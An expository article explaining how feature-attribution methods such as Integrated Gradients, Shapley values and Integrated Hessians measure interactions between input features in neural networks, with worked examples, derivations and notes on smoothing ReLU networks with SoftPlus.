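# Integrated Hessians and other explanations of how input features interact in a neural network

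## What does it mean for two inputs to interact, and why do single-feature scores miss it?

Feature attribution methods explain an individual prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input a number, its share in the result. The inputs might be a loan applicant's income and debts, or the words of a sentence. The resulting list of scores has no entry for effects that arise only when inputs occur together. For example, when a network rates the tone of film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" both matter to the rating of "not bad", but they matter as a pair because "not" reverses "bad". In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) expect a sound model of this kind to show an interaction between a negation and the word it modifies. They argue that the network needs fixing if no such interaction can be detected.

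Several methods therefore score pairs of inputs. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) presented one of them, Integrated Hessians, which applies a single-input attribution method to its own output. What a pairwise score can measure depends on how the single-input scores work and on the exact definition of interaction.

### Scoring one feature at a time

We can treat the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number f(x). Each xᵢ is a feature, such as a column of a table, a pixel, or a word in numerical form. A network that chooses among many classes returns many numbers, and an explanation concerns one of them, such as the score of the predicted class. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to f(x).

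Scoring a feature's contribution requires a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. For a model, the comparison is with a baseline, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data, examples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. The choice matters because the scores explain the difference f(x) − f(x′), not f(x) itself. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of an applicant refused a loan by a model. If the baseline includes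 the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

In a linear model f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, feature i accounts for βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) of the difference between f(x) and f(x′), and these amounts sum to the whole difference. In a non-linear model the slope varies with the input, so the slope at one point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based only on that slope would also be zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

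Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects the slope all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input, with all features changing at once and in proportion. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f in the direction of feature i at that point. The integral averages these slopes, and multiplying by the factor in front, the distance that feature i moves, turns the average slope into an amount of output. In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, the distance is 2 and the score is 1, as it should be. On a real network, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 calls to the network to compute it.

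The IG scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property with the name completeness. To see why, follow the output along the line and write h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores.

The argument holds only if the slopes exist along almost all of the line. They usually do, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an exception. If the function is the larger of x₁ and x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease where the slopes do not exist, so IG is undefined there. The paper also addresses a gap in the case for preferring IG to its competitors. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued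 that IG is the only method that satisfies a short list of desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give new proofs that IG is unique, using four different lists of properties.

### Switching features on and off

The Shapley value is an older method related to IG, but it uses only the baseline and input values of each feature, with no values in between. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. For a model, the members are the features. All features start at their baseline values and are switched to their input values one at a time, and each switch may change the output. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

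The Shapley value thus uses only inputs at the corners of a box, with every feature fully on or fully off, whereas IG uses the points along the box's diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by dividing each feature's change from off to on into m small steps, treating every step as a separate feature, and computing Shapley values for the steps. As m grows, the total for each original feature approaches its IG score, provided f is smooth. This limit is a cost-sharing method from economics that Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. There, f gives the cost of a project as a function of what each participant demands, and the scores are the participants' shares of that cost. Completeness then means that the shares add up to the total cost.

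### When effects do not add up

Two features interact in a model when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, Enouen and Liu trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's 1925 analysis of variance, which drew on decades of crop records. They credit John Tukey with isolating non-additivity as the defining property in 1949. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) say that a function of two features has an interaction if it cannot be written as a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂).

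Four evaluations of the model are enough to put a number on it:

pure pairwise interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(baseline)

Here "first only" means that feature 1 has its value from the input while everything else stays at the baseline. Each of the other three terms contains the baseline output, so subtracting two of them from one removes it once too often, and the last term adds it back. For an additive function, the terms cancel to zero. Tsang and colleagues picture the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. If a plane passes through all four points, the effects are additive, and the size of the interaction measures how far the points are from fitting on a plane.

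With more than two features, the four-term formula for a pair keeps the other features at the baseline. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zeros, the output is zero whenever feature 3 is at its baseline, so the pure pairwise interaction of features 1 and 2 is zero and the whole output is attributed to the three-way interaction. The Möbius transform extends the four-term formula to give one pure effect for every subset of features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses this transform to define interactions.

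A second measure of interaction is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ moves. It is the limit of the four-term sum divided by the rectangle's area as both sides shrink to zero. Conversely, integrating the mixed derivative over the full rectangle gives the four-term sum. For a smooth function of two features, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere exactly when the function is additive. Mixed derivatives are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of f. According to Enouen and Liu, researchers were using them to extract interactions from regression models by 2003 and from small neural networks by 2006.

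The two measures can still disagree about a particular case. The function x₁x₂(1 − x₂) is zero at all four corners of the unit square, so its pure interaction at (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0) is zero. Its mixed derivative, 1 − 2x₂, is positive in one half of the square and negative in the other, and the halves cancel. Tsang and colleagues give the example max(0, x₁ + x₂), which has the form of a single unit in many neural networks. Its mixed derivative is zero except at the crease where the graph's two flat pieces meet, yet its pure interaction at (1, 1) from the baseline (−1, −1) is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. An interaction, like an attribution, depends on the baseline, and moving the baseline to (0, 0) changes the pure interaction to 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

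Interaction is a property of the model and is separate from correlation between features in the data. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) makes this distinction explicitly. A person's height in centimetres and in inches are perfectly correlated, but a model that adds the two has no interaction between them. Two independent coin tosses do interact in a model that multiplies their results. All four terms of the formula come from the model, and data enter only through the choice of baseline. Correlation can still make the terms less trustworthy. The "first only" term might combine a height of 180 centimetres with the baseline's 67 inches, an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output there may mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about the Shapley value, which is computed from many such mixed inputs.

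### Different models, identical scores

The product f = x₁x₂ and the average g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, x₁ = x₂ = α. The slope of the product in x₁ is x₂, so the IG score of x₁ is ∫₀¹ α dα = ½, and by symmetry x₂ also scores ½. The slope of the average in each feature is ½ everywhere, so its scores are ½ and ½ as well. However, the pure interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the average. A third model, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, reaches full output when either feature is on. Its IG scores are also ½ and ½, but its pure interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

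| Model | Output with both on | Output with one on | IG scores | Shapley values | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | −1 |

The scores (½, ½) alone don't determine how the output would change if x₂ went back to zero. The product would fall to zero, the average would fall by half, and the third model's output would stay the same. For any number c, the mixture (1 − c)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + c·x₁x₂ has the same two scores and a pure interaction of c, so the scores do not limit the size or sign of the interaction.

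*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that have mean zero. All three features receive equal Shapley values, although changing x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as much as changing x₁ by the same amount. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) concludes more generally that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies or redundancies among features, which correspond to the positive and negative interactions in the table.

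Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's 2020 preprint of *Explaining Explanations* gives a starker example, a network that computes "exclusive or". Its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. The output at (1, 1) equals the output at the baseline (0, 0), so by completeness the two IG scores sum to zero, and if the function is symmetric in its features, each score is zero. The baseline, where both features are off, gets the same scores. Yet at (1, 1) the features' individual effects are strong and their interaction cancels them. If the low and high outputs are 0 and 1, each feature alone raises the output by 1, and the pure interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

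By completeness, single-feature scores must include the interaction, but methods divide it among the features differently. Sundararajan and Najmi compute both Shapley values and IG scores for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) from the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 216. Alone, x₁ would produce 125 and x₂ would produce 1, which leaves a pure interaction of 90. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, or 45 extra for each feature, because the Shapley value always splits a pure interaction equally among the features involved. The IG scores are 180 and 36, so IG divides the same 90 into 55 and 35. Sundararajan and colleagues find a wider gap between the methods for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). The output of 1 is all interaction, and the Shapley value again splits it equally, while IG gives all of it to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. They call the preference for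 one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Under either method, a feature's score does not show how much of it comes from that feature alone.

### Two readings of a pairwise score

The pure interaction is, on its face, an amount of output: what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members. Regrouping the four terms gives

[f(both) − f(second only)] − [f(first only) − f(baseline)].

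This is the effect of switching feature 1 on while feature 2 is on, minus the same effect while feature 2 is off, so it measures how much feature 2 changes the importance of feature 1. Janizek and colleagues interpret their own score both as a pair's contribution to the output and as an explanation of one feature's importance in terms of another's value. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an older index from game theory that has the second interpretation as an axiom. It requires a pair's score to equal the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is absent.

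An interaction score is easy to misread when it is given as an amount of output. Suppose that "bad" alone lowers a review's rating by 2, "awful" alone lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 3. The pure interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so two negative words get a positive score. Tsang and colleagues object to interaction scores for this reason and prefer to give the pair its joint effect, here −3. Janizek and colleagues reply that these are different quantities and either may be of interest. That seems right, but readers of a chart of pairwise scores need to know that +1 reflects the overlap between the two words, not their tone.

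If we measure an interaction as a change in importance, its size depends on how we measure importance. From a baseline of zeros, the IG score of x₁ is x₁x₂/2 in the product model and x₁/2 in the average. Both scores equal ½ at (1, 1), but only the product's score varies with x₂, so comparing scores across inputs reveals an interaction that the score at one input does not. In the product model, with x₁ at 1, moving x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the IG score of x₁ by ½. The same move raises the effect of switching x₁ on by 1, twice as much, because IG gives half of the interaction to x₂.

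## How does Integrated Hessians score a pair of features?

In the product model x₁x₂ with a baseline of zeros, the IG score of x₁ is x₁x₂/2. This score is a function of both inputs, so IG can divide it between them. The slope of x₁x₂/2 in x₂ is x₁/2, which averages ¼ along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so x₂ receives ¼. By the same calculation, x₁ receives the other ¼. IG therefore attributes half of x₁'s score to x₂.

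Janizek and colleagues turned this step into a general method. Let φᵢ(x) be the IG score of feature i at the input x, with the baseline fixed. If the model is smooth enough, φᵢ is itself a differentiable function of x. The Integrated Hessians (IH) score of the ordered pair (i, j) is the IG score of feature j when φᵢ takes the place of the model:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ)(x)

The scores of all ordered pairs form a square table. The entries in row i add up to the IG score of feature i, and the diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ is the part of that score attributed to feature i alone. An unordered pair {i, j} appears twice in the table, so its total score is Γᵢⱼ + Γⱼᵢ.

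Attribution methods other than IG can also be applied to their own output. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call all methods built this way "serial". They prove that one of these methods dates from 2001, when Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr applied the Shapley value to itself, dividing each player's Shapley value among all the players of a game.

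### The double integral

The derivation treats the IG score as a function of an arbitrary point y:

φᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(y − x′) ) dα

Applying IG to this function for feature j gives an outer integral over a second variable, β:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂yⱼ ( x′ + β(x − x′) ) dβ

Suppose first that i and j are different features. Then yⱼ occurs only inside the integral that defines φᵢ. A small change in yⱼ moves the point x′ + α(y − x′) by only α times as much, so the chain rule produces a factor α:

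∂φᵢ/∂yⱼ (y) = (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(y − x′) ) dα

The outer integral needs this derivative at y = x′ + β(x − x′), a fraction β of the way from the baseline to the input. At that point yᵢ − x′ᵢ equals β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which supplies a factor β. The inner point becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′), because a fraction α of a fraction β of the line is a fraction αβ of the whole. Together these give

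Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ

On the diagonal, yᵢ occurs both inside the integral and in the factor in front of it. The product rule then adds a term that contains the first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ

For a linear model, the second derivative is zero, so the first-order term is the whole score. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of zero, each term equals x²/2. The journal text of Janizek and colleagues has ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in the last denominator, but a diagonal entry involves only feature i. The derivative should be taken with respect to xᵢ twice, as in Butler and colleagues' version of the formula.

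Differentiating inside the integral is valid here if the first and second derivatives of f are continuous. This holds for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not for networks with the common activation ReLU, max(0, x). Those networks need a smooth substitute for ReLU, called SoftPlus, before the method can detect any interactions.

### Points about a third of the way along count most

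The integrand depends on α and β only through their product u = αβ, so a single integral can replace the double one. For a fixed α, u runs from 0 to α as β runs from 0 to 1, and dβ = du/α. Each value of u therefore collects a contribution 1/α from every α between u and 1, and these contributions add up to −ln u. In the language of probability, −ln u is the density of the product of two independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Including the factor αβ = u gives

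Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + u(x − x′) ) du

The score is a weighted sum of the mixed derivative along the same straight line that IG uses. IG weights all points on the line equally. IH gives the point a fraction u of the way from the baseline to the input a weight of −u ln u, which is zero at both ends and highest at u = 1/e, about 37% of the way along. Half of the total weight falls on the first 43% of the line, and only about 2% on the last tenth, so an interaction that occurs only very close to the input barely affects the score. The weights add up to ¼, so the product model, whose mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, scores ¼ at (1, 1).

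Because the weighting is uneven, the score can differ from the pure pairwise interaction. The function x₁x₂(1 − x₂) has zero pure interaction at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Along the diagonal, however, its mixed derivative is positive first and then negative, and the positive part gets more weight, so Γ₁₂ is ¼ − 2/9 = 1/36. For x₁x₂(8/9 − x₂), at the same input and baseline, the IH score is zero but the pure interaction is −1/9. A zero in the table at one input therefore does not prove that two features do not interact.

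The first-order term on the diagonal has a different weight, −ln u, which grows without limit towards the baseline. Half of that weight falls on the 19% of the line nearest the baseline, so a feature's diagonal score depends heavily on how the model behaves there.

### Properties inherited from Integrated Gradients

Completeness applies to φᵢ as it does to any suitable function, and the IG scores of φᵢ are row i of the table:

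Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = φᵢ(x)

The term φᵢ(x′) is zero because its leading factor is x′ᵢ − x′ᵢ. Each row therefore adds up to its feature's IG score, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness.

The scores in row i sum to feature i's IG score because the weights on the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ add up to IG's. Across the row, the second-derivative terms add up to the rate at which this slope changes along the line, weighted by −u ln u. Integration by parts turns this into the slope itself, weighted by 1 + ln u. The extra first-order term on the diagonal adds −ln u to that weight, which leaves 1, the uniform weight that IG uses.

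The table is easy to compute by hand for a polynomial. With a baseline of zeros, IG divides each term among the features in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ gets ⅔ of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets ⅓. Each share is a multiple of the original term, so a second application of IG divides it in the same proportions. For example, the terms of (x₁ + x₂)³ are x₁³, 3x₁²x₂, 3x₁x₂² and x₂³, which equal 125, 75, 15 and 1 at (5, 1). The IG scores are 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂. Each off-diagonal entry gets ⅔ · ⅓ = 2/9 of the two mixed terms, which total 90, so its value is 20.

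| | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Row sum = IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Score of x₂ | 20 | 16 | 36 |

The four entries add up to the output, 216. The pair's pure interaction is 90, but the pair receives only 40 in total. The other 50 goes to the diagonal, which is called leakage.

Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entry as the feature's main effect, which is its IG score minus its interactions with other features. If all the off-diagonal scores in the row are zero, the diagonal entry equals the full IG score, a property they call self-completeness.

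The sensitivity axiom for Integrated Hessians concerns inputs that differ from the baseline in only two features, i and j. Every entry that involves another feature ℓ is zero because it contains the factor xℓ − x′ℓ = 0, so Γᵢᵢ + Γⱼⱼ + 2Γᵢⱼ must equal the entire change in output. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear, so the table for a weighted average of two networks is the same weighted average of their tables.

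Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. IH has this property because it uses only the function's derivatives. An older technique, Neural Interaction Detection, lacks it because it infers interactions from the weights in a network's first layer, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

The table is also symmetric, Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ, because the order of differentiation does not matter when the second derivatives are continuous. We therefore can't interpret Γᵢⱼ too literally as the influence of feature j on the importance of feature i, since the score in the other direction is always the same. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the path, which moves both features at once. In the product model, moving x₂ alone from 0 to 1 raises the IG score of x₁ by ½, but Γ₁₂ is only ¼, because the outer application of IG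 assigns the rest to x₁. Their method holds feature i at its input value and changes only the others, so it can give different scores in the two directions.

These axioms are not unique to IH, since the Shapley value applied to itself also satisfies them all. Baniecki and colleagues compare the two methods on x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros. IH splits the interaction term I = x₁x₂² into 2I/9 for each off-diagonal entry, I/9 for the diagonal entry of x₁ and 4I/9 for that of x₂. The repeated Shapley value puts I/4 in all four entries. With either method, the full table adds up to the output. The axioms guarantee that the scores are consistent, but a reason to prefer one split has to come from the initial choice between IG and the Shapley value.

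### The exclusive-or example

On inputs of 0 and 1, the function f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ computes exclusive or. With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG score of x₁ is

φ₁(x) = x₁ · ∫₀¹ (1 − 2αx₂) dα = x₁ − x₁x₂

The score φ₁ = x₁ − x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 1) because its two terms cancel, and the score of x₂ is also zero there. Applying IG again, this time to φ₁, separates the two terms. It assigns x₁ entirely to feature 1 and splits −x₁x₂ evenly between the two features, so Γ₁₁ = 1 − ½ = ½ and Γ₁₂ = −½.

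| Scores at (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Row sum = IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| Score of x₂ | −½ | +½ | 0 |

All four entries are zero at the baseline, so IH distinguishes two inputs that have identical IG scores. The example can also be used to check the diagonal formula. The second derivative in x₁ alone is zero, so the diagonal entry is just the first-order term, ½. Using the mixed derivative, −2, would instead give ½ − ½ = 0, and the row would no longer add up to the IG score.

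The values in the table violate one axiom as Janizek and colleagues state it. According to their symmetry-preserving axiom, if a model treats features i and j interchangeably and both have the same values at the input and at the baseline, then Γₖᵢ = Γₖⱼ for any feature k. Here the two features are interchangeable, yet Γ₁₁ is ½ and Γ₁₂ is −½. The axiom holds when k is a third feature, because swapping i and j then leaves φₖ unchanged. When k = i, the swap turns φᵢ into φⱼ, so this argument fails.

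Janizek and colleagues ran the same test on a neural network that represents exclusive or. The table at (1, 1) had 5.48 on the diagonal and −5.48 off it. The entries all have the same size because both IG scores are zero and the table is symmetric, so one number determines all four. The negative sign off the diagonal shows that each feature weakens the other's effect. The numbers are larger than ½ because they are in units of the network's raw output, which is not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

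The network also shows why the method integrates along a path instead of using the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian at the input as interaction scores. Those entries would work for the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose mixed derivative is −2 everywhere. But the network's output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so all the second derivatives are zero there and the plain Hessian shows no interaction. The function curves between these inputs, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses that region. A gradient taken at a single point has the same problem where a function is flat, which Sundararajan and colleagues gave as a reason for integrating gradients.

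### Averaging over many baselines

A single baseline hides any feature that has the same value in the input, as with the loan applicant's age. A black baseline image hides black pixels in this way even when their blackness matters to the prediction, and in IH their whole rows and columns are zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the choice of one baseline by averaging IG over baselines from the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, has the formula

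EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) ]

where E is the average over random training examples x′ and random numbers α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one repeatedly draws an x′ and an α, computes the expression in brackets and averages the results. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmark measures for single-feature scores, all on synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients did better on 17, mostly by a few percent. Their significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the measures as independent trials, when many are variants of one another.

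Janizek and colleagues carry the idea over to pairs under the name Expected Hessians:

Γᴱᴳᵢⱼ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) ]

"Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks" describes Expected Hessians as Expected Gradients applied to itself, but both steps use the same random baseline, so the result is the average of the Integrated Hessians tables for the individual baselines. With a single baseline, it reduces to Integrated Hessians. The diagonal has the same extra first-order term as in Integrated Hessians.

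Averaging over baselines can change an explanation considerably. Suppose the baselines for exclusive or are the four corners of the square, each equally likely, and the input is (1, 1). The factor (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂) is non-zero only for the baseline (0, 0), so the off-diagonal score shrinks from −½ to −⅛. For the diagonal entry of x₁, the baseline (0, 0) gives ½, and the baseline (0, 1) gives −1 because switching x₁ on while x₂ is on lowers the output by 1. The other two baselines give zero, so the average is again −⅛. All four entries are therefore −⅛, and they add up to −½, which is the output 0 minus the average output over the baselines, ½. The input (0, 0) gets exactly the same table. The contrast between the two inputs under IH therefore came from choosing one of them as the baseline, and it disappears when the scores are averaged over all four corners.

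Janizek and colleagues tested four choices of baseline on simulated data in which the target was a sum of products of feature pairs. They ranked the interactions by score, replaced the top-ranked interactions with noise and measured how fast the error of a retrained network grew. Averaging over training examples worked best, followed by averaging over random points within the features' ranges. Both beat the two single baselines, which were the vector of minimum values and one random point.

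The single baselines in that test were poor, though. The features were independent, and in a model that adds up products of independent features, averaging over the training distribution gives the same pairwise scores as using one baseline at the feature means. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding an extreme baseline than for averaging. Janizek and colleagues do not expect averaging to help where a natural single baseline exists.

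### From pairs to triples

Butler and colleagues treat attribution as an operation on functions, like differentiation. The operator Aᵢ takes a model f and returns its IG score for feature i as a new function of the input. Applying two operators in turn gives the pairwise score AᵢAⱼf, and the formulas match those of IH. The operators are linear, and their order does not matter. For an additive model f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), applying two different operators gives zero. Applying Aᵢ twice to such a model gives the same result as applying it once, which is the change in fᵢ between baseline and input.

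Janizek and colleagues noted that IG could be applied more than twice but did not pursue it. The operator theory extends directly to three features, with AᵢAⱼAₖf as their score. Adding up these scores over k gives the pairwise score of i and j. For three different features, the score is a weighted sum of the third mixed derivative, with weight (u ln u)²/2. Like the weight for pairs, this weight peaks 37% of the way along the line, but more sharply.

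Triples can reveal differences that a pairwise table misses. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the model 3x₁x₂x₃ has ⅓ in all nine entries of its IH table. So does the model

(4/3)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

which contains no three-way term. The third-order score of features 1, 2 and 3 is 1/9 in the first model and 0 in the second. The price is a larger explanation: eight features have 64 scores for ordered pairs and 512 for ordered triples. Some of these are hard to interpret. Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between A₁A₁A₂f and A₁A₂A₂f is not intuitive, and they suggest adding such scores together for display.

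They checked the theory on data from a known function of eight variables:

f = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

Each variable was uniform between 0 and 1, and the outputs contained a little random noise. The model was a Gaussian process, which produces a smooth curve or surface through data, fitted to 500 samples. Its attributions were computed by approximating each integral with 100 points. In the correct pairwise pattern, features 1, 2 and 3 all interact with one another, as do 6, 7 and 8. Feature 5 interacts only with 6, and feature 4 interacts with no other feature. The second-order scores reproduced this pattern, and the third-order scores recovered the expected triples. Adding up the pairwise scores also gave approximately the same single-feature scores as computing IG directly.

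This confirms that the formulas work when the fitted model is smooth and close to the true function. But the test uses only one function with weak noise, compares the results with the truth by eye, and does not involve a neural network.

Butler and colleagues also explained a model of house prices in Taipei, fitted to 416 observations of six features. They drew the pairwise scores for three randomly chosen houses as graphs, with features as points and interactions as lines. The single-feature scores differed between houses, but the graphs were similar. In the graphs, distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acted jointly. The model was a quadratic formula passed through an S-shaped function. The quadratic part has the same mixed derivatives for every house, so some similarity between the graphs follows from the choice of model.

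## How is it computed on real networks, and at what cost?

Networks of ReLU units lack the continuous second derivatives that Integrated Hessians requires. Each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, and has a kink at z = 0. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one. Its second derivatives are zero inside the regions and do not exist on the borders. All of its interactions come from the borders, but the sample points where a program evaluates the Hessian will almost never fall on one.

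### A single unit with a kink

The unit f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so its pure interaction is 1. At the point (u, u) on the line from baseline to input, the ReLU's input z is 2u − 1. The slope of f with respect to each feature is therefore 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so each feature gets an IG score of ½.

When the Hessian is zero, the off-diagonal entries of the IH table are also zero. Each diagonal entry is just its first-order term, the integral of −ln u from ½ to 1, which is about 0.153. The table therefore sums to 0.307, although the output rises by 1.

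The missing amount is at the kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A smooth function that imitates the unit has to fit the same rise in slope into a narrow band around z = 0. As the band narrows, the integral for Γ₁₂ picks out the weight −u ln u at u = ½, which is ½ ln 2. We then halve it, because z moves twice as fast as u:

Γ₁₂ → (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

The second-derivative term also contributes 0.173 to the diagonal entry. Adding the first-order term, 0.153, gives 0.327 after rounding, and each row again sums to ½.

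### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Janizek and colleagues get these missing terms by swapping every ReLU for a smooth curve when they compute the explanation. The weights stay as they are, and the network needs no retraining. The curve is

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Here β sets how sharp the bend is and is unrelated to the integration variable of the same name. The journal text of Janizek and colleagues has a minus sign in the exponent, which would produce the mirror image of the intended curve. SoftPlus differs most from ReLU at the kink, by (ln 2)/β. The slope of SoftPlus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is a hump with height β/4 and an area of 1 for any β.

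Networks with smooth activations don't need this step. The language model DistilBERT uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so Janizek and colleagues applied their method to it directly.

The replacement does change the model, and β decides by how much. For the unit above, the results are:

| β | Pure interaction | Γ₁₂ | Γ₁₁ | Sum of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.059 | 0.441 | 1 |
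| 10 | 0.86 | 0.169 | 0.331 | 1 |
| Sharp limit | 1 | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1 |

At β = 10 the IH score is within 3% of its limit. The pure interaction is further off because (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the kink, where the two curves differ most. At β = 1 the IH score has lost two thirds of its value, but the table still adds up to 1 because completeness holds for the smoothed network. Checking the sum therefore can't detect that smoothing has removed an interaction.

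To support replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, Janizek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues that the change barely affects a trained network's outputs and single-feature scores. The proof doesn't cover pairwise scores, which can be much more sensitive. For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, has a pure interaction of 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. The kink lies at the baseline, where the weight −u ln u is zero. Γ₁₂ is about −0.23 at β = 10 and −0.05 at β = 100, and it approaches zero as β grows and SoftPlus gets closer to ReLU. The interaction disappears from the scores because the unit has no constant term, so its output is linear along any straight path from zero. The same is true of a whole ReLU network without constant terms. For such models, a pairwise score from a zero baseline depends on the choice of β as much as on the network.

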